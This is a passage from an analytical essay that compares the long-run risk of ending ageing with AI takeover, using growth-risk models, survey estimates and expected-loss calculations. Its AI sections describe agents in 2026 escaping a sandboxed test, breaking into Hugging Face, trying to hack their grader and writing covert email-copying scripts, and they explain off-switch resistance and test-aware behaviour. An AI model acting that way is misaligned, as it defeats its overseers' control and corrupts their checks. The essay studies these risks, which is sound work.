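*S* = e^(−*X*), with *X* = ∫ δ(*A*)/*s* d*A*

where *s* is the speed at which technology advances. Each level of technology contributes its yearly risk multiplied by the time spent there, and that time is longer when progress is slower. The table shows an invented case in which civilisation must pass through a dangerous stretch of technology that takes 100 years at today's speed and carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year.

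| Speed of progress | Years in the dangerous stretch | Chance of getting through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today's speed | 100 | 82% |
| 10% slower | 111 | 80% |
| Half speed | 200 | 67% |
| One-tenth of today's speed | 1,000 | 14% |
| Complete stop | no end | zero |

If technology stops advancing for good while any constant risk remains, a catastrophe will eventually happen. Going backwards wouldn't help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

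The table also suggests that a mild slowdown does limited harm. Extrapolating from the deaths of star scientists gives an 8% loss of outsiders' papers, which is far from the near-standstill that would make survival unlikely. Without dangerous technologies, even a long delay adds little existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural existential risks are below 1 in 870,000 per year, which adds up to about 0.1% over 1,000 years.

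Another reason to keep growing is that richer people are more willing to give up consumption for safety, as in Jones's work on growth and safety. An extended version of the model includes this choice. The yearly risk is proportional to *A*^α*x*^β, where *x* is the share of possible consumption people keep. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling technology doubles the risk when *x* stays the same. But if people also cut *x* by a third, the risk is 11% lower than before technology doubled, and they still consume a third more. Risk can therefore rise while a society is getting rich and fall later, and faster growth brings the safer period forward.

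The dangers discussed so far come from technologies that already exist, such as knowing how to build nuclear weapons. Developing something new can also be dangerous. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give as examples research in a frontier virology laboratory and building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. If the yearly risk from such work is proportional to *s*^ζ, the total risk over a given stretch of technology is proportional to *s*^(ζ−1). When ζ is 1, an experiment's risk doesn't depend on how quickly the next one follows, so slowing down doesn't change the total risk. When ζ is 2, halving the speed halves the total risk. When ζ is ½, halving the speed raises it by about 40%. For this kind of risk, stopping completely is safest, because nobody then does the dangerous experiments.

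Bradshaw's claim that slower progress increases safety is therefore right about some dangers and wrong about others. It is most plausible for a technology that people could get right with more preparation and least plausible for weapons they already have. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. They warn that their results that rely on policy assume governments balance safety and consumption sensibly. Other researchers have argued that real governments fall far short of this.

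In one of their examples, protective laws and habits improve over time at a pace that doesn't depend on technology, so that the yearly risk after *t* years is *A*/(1+*t*)², where *A* is the level of technology. If *A* grows as (1+*t*)^0.5, the total risk is finite and civilisation may survive. If *A* grows as (1+*t*)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain, because protection doesn't speed up with technology.

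Ending ageing might slow the adoption of safeguards more than it slows technology, since the evidence points to a much larger slowdown in moral and political change than in science. A society could then keep inventing dangerous technologies at nearly the old rate but take more than twice as long to agree on rules for them. People with centuries ahead of them would have more reason to demand such rules, but not far more unless they were very patient.

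## What misaligned AI threatens, and how likely it is

Slower generational replacement would take many decades to do serious harm, so people would have time to notice and respond. Some AI researchers think that misaligned AI could take control of the world within years and that nobody could then undo it.

### How a takeover could happen

The argument that AI could take over starts with developers' attempts to build systems that outperform people at work that brings power, such as research, hacking, persuasion and running organisations. The main objection is that such systems may stay weak at important tasks, especially physical ones. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, in which 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, but 22.3% thought AGI already existed.

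The next step is that capable systems may have goals nobody intended. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than by writing down its goals, and it can learn to pursue the score instead of what they wanted. They can test for this and retrain the system, but their tests may miss some cases. Robin Hanson, the economist who doubts that immortality would stabilise values, has another objection. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he compares the problem to that of an employee acting for an owner, and says research on such relationships doesn't find that the problem gets worse when the employee is smarter. But that research is about people, who need wages, fear prison and can't copy themselves.

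A system with almost any goal has a reason to resist interference. Suppose it gets 1 point for finishing a task, and there is a 10% chance that people will switch it off first. Disabling the off switch raises its expected score from 0.9 to 1, whatever the task is. Money, computing power and extra copies of itself would help with most tasks too. One objection is that this reasoning applies only to systems that plan ahead and choose actions almost entirely for their outcome. Another is that developers can penalise tampering. If a system loses its point whenever developers catch it tampering, then tampering raises its expected score only when the chance of getting caught is below 10%.

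The outcome then depends on oversight. People can't check all the work of a very fast system, and a system that recognises a test could behave well until the test ends. But developers can use AI systems to monitor one another, and clumsy early attempts to gain power should give some warning before a competent one.

If each of these four steps had a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of takeover would be about 6%. At 80% each, it would be about 41%. So people who disagree moderately about each step can disagree widely about the chance of takeover.

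### What AI agents did in 2026

The best evidence on goals and oversight comes from a security failure at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. About 1,200 agents reached the internet without authorisation, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) puts the number involved in the break-in at 700.

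OpenAI called these actions an unintended by-product of the agents trying to solve the test. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents communicated through unauthorised channels and, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also tried to break into the system grading them. This supports the claims that a system can pursue a goal in ways its developers did not want, and that access to other computers can help with a goal as narrow as passing a test.

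Oversight also failed for a time. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI seems to have lost control for some days before regaining it, whereas people would not regain control after a takeover.

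The incident doesn't show that the agents wanted lasting power. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The motive makes little difference to the victim of a break-in, but it matters more for takeover, because a system pursuing only a test score may have no reason to keep control once the test is over. OpenAI was also testing hacking, so the agents' behaviour may be a poor guide to how systems behave when doing office work. The damage was limited, and OpenAI said the attack did not affect customer data or Hugging Face's service.

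Less serious incidents seem to be common. *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, so a safety measure may have produced an unintended goal.

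People can also blame AI too readily. When disruptions hit Microsoft, an airline, a bank and the American aviation regulator in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed instead to a router installation, a software bug and a network-capacity problem.

Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but well short of an existential catastrophe, because people could probably recover from it.

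### Whether AI will speed up its own development

The July agents were not capable enough to take over the world. How soon later systems might be able to depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a paper on this question. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

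*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's summary of the paper, reports that AI systems did 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact figure deserves some caution. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days. Stan adds that the paper's tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

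Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and expert-level systems could add the equivalent of millions more. Whether this would cause runaway progress depends on how quickly research gets harder. A simple model takes the quality of AI software, *S*, to be proportional to *R*^*r*, where *R* is all the research done so far. If AI does all the research, *R* grows in proportion to *S*, and the speed of progress is proportional to

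*S*^(1 − 1/*r*)

Progress keeps accelerating when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper* (Dong, 2026) reports that Hinton's paper cites central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. At those values, full automation could make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's speed would take about five weeks.

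In the simple model, if *r* is 1.9, the top of the range, software has to become about 130 times better for progress to go ten times faster than it did when automation was first complete. If *r* is 1.2, the bottom of the range, software has to become a million times better, and it might well reach physical or theoretical limits first.

Hinton and his co-authors say that such an explosion is far from certain. According to Olson, the obstacles they mention include limited computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some experts thought full automation was coming, while others saw AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Anthropic's figures, which are more than a year newer, make the second view harder to hold, although supervising the remaining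 work could still be the bottleneck.

Fast progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to find and correct unintended goals. According to GovAI's summary, people may have little or no oversight of automated research, and a small lead for one company or country could become decisive. Fast progress could therefore help a person or government, as well as a misaligned system, seize power.

### How likely researchers think it is

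The largest survey of AI researchers with published results on this question dates from 2023. One version of the question asked how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high figures.

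Several researchers gave higher estimates in 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused leading companies of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and estimated the probability. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports his estimate and two others.

| Who | Outcome | Period and conditions | Probability |
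| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No time limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Next ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

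These figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, while 70% over three years is about 33% a year. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

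Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate on a similar question was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The people who came were presumably already worried. Named experts who volunteer a number are probably unusual too, though some have seen unreleased systems that most survey respondents haven't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys can over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and that answers change substantially with a question's wording.

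The Cybernews survey is much more recent than the 2023 one, but it was small and its respondents weren't asked for probabilities. Of the researchers surveyed, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect to be good, while 29.1% expected it to be bad. Most respondents saw the main risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society.

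Estimates of "catastrophe" often cover harms much smaller than takeover. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. In that study, harm is catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so Amodei's botnet could qualify without killing anyone.

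The evidence does not easily rule out a risk of a few per cent, or one of several tens of per cent. An estimate far below 1 per cent would require either much more confidence in oversight than the events of 2026 justify, or a strong reason to think that AI will stop improving.

### What the sceptics say

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof, and that predictions of extinction are not. This is a fair criticism of a bare percentage such as Hubinger's 10%, which nobody could check even in 2036. But researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether agents break out of test environments or whether AI can do research without help. Recent results on both have been worrying.

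Other sceptics question how software could kill people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a very intelligent system could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies that such work depends on many practical details going right, and that if it were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that if a disaster destroyed the world's institutions, something else would still have to kill the scattered survivors.

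These objections give more reason to doubt extinction than takeover. A system that controlled weapons, factories and communications could leave most people alive and still decide humanity's future. The 2023 survey question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so we can't tell from the answers how likely researchers think each one is.

Hanson objected in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, because most innovation consists of many small improvements. If AI arrived in a single leap at an unpredictable time, with an average wait of 200 years, the chance of it arriving next year would be 0.5%, which he agreed would be high enough to act on. If progress is gradual, the wait might be only 10% shorter or longer than expected, so the chance for next year would be close to zero. Preparing decades in advance would then be like asking people in the year 1000 to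 study nuclear war.

Hanson's timeline now looks much too long. AI already does a quarter of the research at a leading company, which makes another century's wait for human-level AI in every field seem unlikely. His prediction that people would see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late has held up better. The July break-in was such a sign, and OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models. But Hanson also said that people should start dealing with most problems once they appear in a substantial form, and by that rule people should probably be working on misaligned AI now.

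### Whether a takeover would be stagnation

A misaligned AI civilisation might discover new physics, build faster than any human economy and spread to other stars. Of the four parts of dynamism, science and the economy could speed up enormously while people lost all influence over the other two, values and power. Takeover would still be a form of lock-in for humanity, because AI systems don't age and can keep backup copies, so people couldn't wait for their rulers to die.

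In his essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill considers the view that the only predictable way to improve the very long-run future is to make sure that some civilisation exists. He argues that people who hold this view can't use it to oppose AI takeover, because the AI would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. To call takeover bad in the long run, they would have to judge that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that judgement while refusing to judge, for instance, whether a future dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China.

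He thinks that how bad even extinction would be depends partly on the quality of whatever civilisation replaced ours. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation and, if none did, around a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. On those figures, our part of the universe would stay empty in at most a quarter of cases. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than it first appears.

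This makes takeover similar to the danger from ending ageing, because either would do any permanent harm mostly by leaving power with people or AIs that have the wrong values. Long-lived people would at least keep recognisably human values, including some concern for their own children, whereas an AI's goals might be an accident of its training. An AI civilisation might also contain no conscious experience, in which case even great achievements might benefit nobody. But current AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their values might not be wholly alien. Nobody knows enough about machine consciousness or the goals of future systems to be confident either way.

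MacAskill's argument matters less on a person-affecting view, because a takeover that killed the 8.3 billion people now alive would be a disaster for them no matter how good the civilisation that followed was.

### AI as the next generation

Some people think AI could be a legitimate successor to humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. If each generation must eventually hand the world to descendants it can't control, perhaps refusing to make way for AI is the same mistake as refusing to make way for the young.

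Nostalgebraist comes close to this view in an essay that traces fear of AI to the wish to defeat death. Nostalgebraist argues that earlier generations accepted that they would die and that their descendants would change the world in ways they couldn't imagine. People who hope never to die need not accept this, and Nostalgebraist accuses them of wanting to "strangle posterity" and "freeze time in place".

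Many of the people who first worried about AI also hoped to defeat ageing, which gives the link some historical support. But the two attitudes need not go together. Elon Musk warns about AI and also thinks death keeps society from ossifying, while Bostrom would accept some danger from AI partly because it might end ageing. Where the fear of AI came from also doesn't affect whether it is justified.

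One of Andy McKenzie's replies in *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible* is that most earlier generations didn't expect death to be the end, because belief in an afterlife was widespread. That doesn't really answer Nostalgebraist, who is concerned with control over this world, which people who expected to go to heaven still had to give up. McKenzie also finds the views of authors from past centuries, such as Francis Bacon and Benjamin Franklin, very relatable, and infers that future humans should be less foreign to us than AI would be. But he chose authors who shared his own attitude to death, and a typical villager of Bacon's time might seem much stranger.

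His strongest reply is that earlier generations would almost certainly have fought against letting all humans, including their own children, die and be replaced by AI. A takeover would happen to living people of every age against their will, whereas in ordinary succession the old die anyway and people they love inherit the world. This is a good reason to reject takeover even if AI systems had valuable lives of their own.

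The successor view is more plausible for AI that people choose to give a share of the future, after learning what it values and whether it is conscious. Misaligned AI fails that condition by definition, because its goals are not the ones its makers intended. It might also bring less renewal than a human generation does, because millions of AI workers could be copies of one model and all receive the same update at once, whereas children grow up with different genes, parents and experiences.

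### How AI could slow change without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI might weaken people's influence even if no system ever tried to gain power. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, competition will push institutions to use it, and people will lose much of their ability to bargain. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies and its security from robots has less to fear from a strike or a mass protest.

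The effects could reinforce one another, because people with less economic power would find it harder to influence laws, and weaker laws would protect their economic position less. David Krueger, a co-author of the paper, told the L.A. Times in 2026 that "we are handing over more and more power" to AI as it automates the economy.

People might keep control of AI by keeping their votes and property and directing it to act for them, at least where institutions are strong and ownership is widely shared. But voters would have to defend this arrangement for a very long time against companies and countries that gained from weakening it. If they failed, the economy could keep changing rapidly, as it could after an AI takeover, while ordinary people had less and less say in its direction.

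AI could also make people's opinions more alike. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which language models learn beliefs from people, repeat those beliefs to users, and then learn from what the users write. The researchers tested the idea with simulations and with records of people's conversations with GPT models. They found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of conversations after new versions were released, as the hypothesis predicts. A change in who used the models, or what they used them for, might produce a similar drop, so this is only suggestive evidence that the models narrowed people's views.

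A simple calculation shows how such a loop could interact with an end to ageing. Suppose the models learn the average opinion and repeat it, and each person's opinion moves 2% of the way towards that average every year. The average doesn't change, but the spread of opinion shrinks by 2% a year unless newcomers bring the original variety of views.

| Share of people replaced each year | Spread of opinion in the long run, compared with today |
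| --- | --- |
| 1.25% (everyone dies at 80) | 49% |
| 0.1% (no ageing, constant population) | 16% |
| None | Falls towards zero |

In this invented case, normal turnover preserves about half of the original spread of opinion, and ending ageing removes most of that half. New moral views usually start with a minority, so a society with so little variety could have trouble finding its mistakes even if its members were willing to listen. Developers could weaken the loop by training models to present unpopular views fairly. If they don't, and children learn from the same models as their elders, newcomers' views will vary less than the table assumes, and even normal turnover will preserve less diversity of opinion.

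## Methods for comparing the two risks

AI takeover could end people's influence within years, while a society without ageing might take centuries to become rigid. Philosophers who study the long-run future rank such dangers by asking how much of the future's total value each would destroy. They mostly take the impersonal view, which also counts people who may never exist.

### Bostrom's four classes of catastrophe

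Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) rates a risk by its probability, its severity and its scope, meaning how many people and generations it affects. A risk is existential if it would crush the prospects of all or almost all future generations. Neither a dark age that eventually ended nor a brief global tyranny would qualify. Ageing appears on his chart of risks, but outside the existential area.

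He then sorts existential catastrophes into four classes based on technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible.

| Class | What happens to humanity | Could AI takeover cause it? | Could ending ageing cause it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | Dies out before maturity | Yes, if no lasting AI civilisation follows | Not directly |
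| Permanent stagnation | Survives but never reaches maturity | Yes, if the AI blocks further progress | Only if technology stops advancing for good |
| Flawed realisation | Reaches maturity but irreversibly wastes most of its potential | Yes | Yes, if people lock in bad values |
| Subsequent ruination | Reaches maturity in good condition, then loses its prospects | Yes | Yes, through a later lock-in |

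Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, which can include machines. If AI killed every human and built a lasting civilisation, the result would therefore not be extinction in his sense. It would be a flawed realisation if the civilisation contained little of value. His example is a world of machines without conscious experience.

Permanent stagnation is a poor fit for the worry about long lives. The closest version is what Bostrom calls plateauing, where progress levels off far below technological maturity. The evidence on ageing scientists points to slower progress, which is much less severe than a plateau. Bostrom thinks recent rapid change makes plateauing look less imminent, though a stable global regime might block new technology. He also expects that the longer a plateau lasts, the more likely something is to break it. Even with only a 1% chance of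 ending in each century, a plateau would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years. The worry about values and power fits better under flawed realisation, because a society could develop every possible technology and still use it badly.

Bostrom considers all four classes comparably serious, since each could destroy nearly everything the future might contain. Suppose humanity could have lasted 500 million years, but stayed at today's level for 100,000 years and then died out. It would have used 0.02% of the available time and missed all the improvements in people's lives. A permanent plateau would therefore be almost as great a loss as extinction. The same reasoning counts against giving up advanced AI forever, if people can't reach technological maturity without it, but it doesn't apply to a temporary slowdown.

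Bostrom also hopes a mature civilisation would achieve long lives, among other things. He suggests that permanently preventing people from transforming human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. If so, a permanent worldwide ban on life extension, adopted to keep society open to change, could cause the kind of loss its supporters wanted to prevent.

### Delays and permanent losses

Bostrom had compared delay with extinction ten years earlier in his article "Astronomical Waste". Every year of delay in settling space wastes a vast amount of energy that could have supported people. But because galaxies last for billions of years, he calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. At that rate, the 80 extra years that a moral change might take in a society without ageing would be about as bad as a 1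 in 12 million chance of extinction.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, extends this to other kinds of change. He imagines a curve, *v*(*t*), for the value of everything happening at time *t*. If humanity lasts for τ years and the curve's average height is *v̄*, the total value of the future is *v̄*τ. The table gives approximate losses from small harmful changes, assuming they don't alter the date when humanity ends. Here *v*₀ is the value of a year now and *v*_τ is the value of a year at the end.

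| Change | Effect on the curve | Value lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay of *d* years | Moves it to the right | (*v*_τ − *v*₀)*d* |
| Slow-down to a fraction *s* of normal speed | Stretches it sideways | (*v*_τ − *v̄*)(1/*s* − 1)τ |
| Loss of a fixed amount *c* in every year | Moves it down | *c*τ |
| Diminution, or reduction of every year's value by a fraction *f* | Shrinks its height | *fv̄*τ |
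| Reduction in the chance of survival by a fraction *f* | Shrinks the expected value | *fv̄*τ |

A delay causes the same loss whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, because *d* isn't multiplied by τ. A slow-down can also cause very little loss. Suppose value would normally climb steadily for 10,000 years, then stay at a plateau for the rest of a 500-million-year future. If progress ran at only 39% of its normal speed, the figure suggested by the crude estimate for American opinion, the climb would take about 25,600 years. The loss would equal about 7,800 years of value at the plateau, or 0.0016% of the total.

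Locking in worse values would be a diminution. If it made every later year 1% worse, the loss would be 1% of the future's total value, the same as from a 1% cut in the chance of survival. That is over 600 times the loss from the slow-down, so a small permanent change in values can matter far more than a very long delay.

Ord also considers temporary changes. If society falls *d* years behind and later catches up, the loss is roughly (*v*_e − *v*₀)*d*, where *v*_e is the value of a year at the time it catches up. If a year is then worth twice as much as a year now, an 80-year delay loses the equivalent of 80 years at today's level. That loss is large for the people who live through it but tiny compared with 500 million years.

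These formulas change if progress brings humanity's end closer. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) gives the example of a technology that would inevitably cause extinction soon after its discovery. In that case, a one-year delay adds a year at today's level, and every later year still happens. But if humanity will end on a fixed date, for instance when the sun burns out, humanity gains a year at today's level and loses one at the final level. If those final years are ten times as good as present ones, delay does more harm than good on average when the chance of a fixed date is above 10%.

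*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also treats extinction as the main issue in deciding whether to speed up science. It finds only weak evidence that faster science meaningfully raises extinction risk, and recommends pursuing faster science and safer technology as separate goals. On that advice, slower science caused by longer lives would be a drawback and should not be relied on as a safety measure.

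Ord is more hopeful about speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others, such as moral and institutional progress relative to technology. Ending ageing would probably do the reverse, since the evidence suggests it would slow moral and political change more than science. Ending ageing could therefore be harmful even if delaying all progress equally would be harmless.

### An expected-loss calculation

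A simple way to compare the two risks is to multiply each event's probability by the share of the future's value it would destroy. The inputs below are invented.

| Event | Probability | Share of future value lost | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI takeover | 5% | 90% | 0.045 |
| Lock-in caused by ending ageing | 0.1% | 50% | 0.0005 |
| Temporary slowdown that wastes 1,000 years out of 500 million | 100% | 0.0002% | 0.000002 |

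On these numbers, the expected loss from takeover is 90 times that from lock-in. The two would be equal if the probability of lock-in were 9% (0.045/0.5). That is higher than Caplan's 5% guess for a lasting world totalitarian government, and his guess covers all causes, while the table should include only the risk added by ending ageing. The temporary slowdown is certain in this example, but its expected loss is 250 times smaller than that from lock-in and 22,500 times smaller than that from takeover.

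Takeover remains the larger risk under quite different assumptions. If the probability of takeover were 0.5%, it would still be nine times worse than lock-in. If an AI civilisation preserved half of the future's value, takeover would be 50 times worse. A locked-in regime could be worse than an empty universe, destroying more than 100% of the future's value. If it destroyed 200%, takeover would still be about 22 times worse.

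Someone would have to put the chance of takeover at about 0.06% for the two risks to be equal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about AI risk may make causes such as poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. A strong sceptic about AI risk therefore has more reason to work on those problems than to worry about long lives, unless there is separate evidence for lock-in.

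The 0.1% estimate may be less reliable than it looks. Bostrom warns that when an analysis gives a very low probability, the chance that the analysis is wrong can be much higher than that probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind the 0.1% is badly mistaken and the true figure is 5%. The overall probability is then 0.59%, and takeover is only about 15 times worse than lock-in. Most of that 0.59% comes from the chance that the reasoning about long-lived societies is wrong, which is a real possibility because nobody has observed such a society.

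How much the temporary slowdown matters depends mainly on how long humanity will last. If humanity had only about 22,000 years left, certainly wasting 1,000 of them would be as bad as a 5% risk of AI takeover. Someone who expects civilisation to end fairly soon for other reasons should therefore take slow progress much more seriously. But a slowdown wastes 1,000 years only if life during it is worth nothing, or if it delays a much better future by more than 1,000 years.

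### What would have happened anyway

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* recommends judging a change by its significance, persistence and contingency. Significance is how much better or worse the world is while the change lasts, and persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how far the outcome depends on the event in question, so it is low if the outcome would have happened sooner or later anyway. Multiplying the three gives the change's long-run importance. The expected-loss calculation covers significance and persistence in the share of value lost, but contingency is easy to forget.

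Ignoring the chance that lock-in would happen even with normal lifespans would probably exaggerate the danger from ending ageing, because most routes to lock-in would exist anyway. If there were an 80% chance that an equally bad lock-in would have happened with normal lifespans, the expected loss from ending ageing would fall from 0.0005 to 0.0001.

Takeover may not be fully contingent either, because if one company avoids it, a rival's system might still cause it later. If preventing one takeover had a 50% chance of only delaying it, the expected benefit would halve. Ord thinks contingency is a serious problem for many attempts to improve the long-run future, because other people would often make the same improvement later. He thinks preventing existential catastrophes avoids this problem more easily, because their victims can't undo the damage.

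Takeover also seems the larger danger because its effects could last longer. A terrible regime that lasted 10,000 years would occupy only 0.002% of a 500-million-year future. To cause the 50% loss in the example, its rulers would need AI to enforce their rule or backup copies of themselves. A misaligned AI would have these capabilities from the start.

### Where more work would help most

The larger risk is not always the better one to work on. People in the effective altruism movement often choose between problems by their importance (or scale), neglectedness and tractability. A problem is neglected if few people work on it, and tractable if more work would solve a substantial part of it.

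*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) applies this method to two broad goals. "Surviving" means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, including through AI takeover. "Flourishing" means making the future better if that loss doesn't happen. MacAskill supposes, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that the future after survival would be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2% of the best future's value (20% × 10%), while guaranteeing the best future after survival would add 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. Raising the quality of the future after survival from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as guaranteeing survival.

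Lock-in through long lives would usually be a failure to flourish, but slower generational replacement is only one of the ways the future could fall short. This calculation therefore doesn't establish that working on it should take priority over working on takeover. The 72% is also the gain from completely solving the problem of flourishing, and nobody knows how to do that. MacAskill considers low tractability the strongest argument against prioritising flourishing, and concludes only that the two goals are of roughly similar priority.

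He also argues that preventing extinction may be worth less than it appears, because a world that narrowly escapes disaster is likely to be badly coordinated or otherwise vulnerable. The same could be true of a world that only just avoids AI takeover.

Some work on the risk from long lives could be worthwhile even if that risk is small, because it is neglected. Suppose that AI takeover has 90 times the expected loss but receives 1,000 times as much money, and that a 1% increase in spending solves the same share of either problem. An extra dollar would then do about 11 times as much good (1,000/90) if spent on lock-in through long lives rather than on takeover. This could be true of the first few researchers who study term limits and inheritance rules for people who don't age. It wouldn't justify moving large numbers of people from AI safety, because the smaller problem would soon stop being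 neglected. The smaller problem is also less urgent, since no treatment that ends ageing exists yet.

### Published comparisons

Few people have directly compared ending ageing with AI takeover. MacAskill comes closest. He estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. In his essay for Forethought, he lists six such developments, including the arrival of the first immortal beings.

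An invented breakdown shows roughly what this could imply for immortality. If extinction and AI takeover caused just under half of the fall, they would account for about 17% of the variance. If the six other developments shared the rest equally, immortality would account for about 3%. The ratio is about six, compared with 90 in the expected-loss example. However, variance doesn't measure harm, because immortal people could lock in good values as well as bad ones. MacAskill is also thinking mainly of immortality that arrives through advanced AI, so the estimate doesn't show what ending ageing alone would do.

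In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, the investor Peter Thiel acknowledged dangers from AI but saw stagnation as the alternative to developing it. He also feared that people frightened by AI and other technologies would accept an oppressive world government. Thiel doesn't blame longer lives for stagnation, and has funded research on ageing. His argument therefore supports the view that stagnation can be as serious a risk as AI, but not that ending ageing would cause stagnation.

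### Cotton-Barratt's buttons

In *Against immortality?*, Cotton-Barratt relies on imagined choices instead of calculations. He does not want to press an imagined button that would have ended ageing in the past, partly because food limited most populations then, so more people might have died of starvation or violence. He is confident about raising life expectancy today by 10% or 50%, more because he senses an implicit contract with everyone now alive than because of the consequences.

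A reader replied by proposing two smaller buttons, one that gives everyone an extra year of youthful life and one that takes away a year of old age. Anyone who wants neither pressed must explain why people already live for the ideal length of time. This is a good test of the argument about dynamism. If everyone died at 60 instead of 80, turnover in a constant population would rise by a third, from 1.25% to 1.67% a year, but hardly anyone would choose that.

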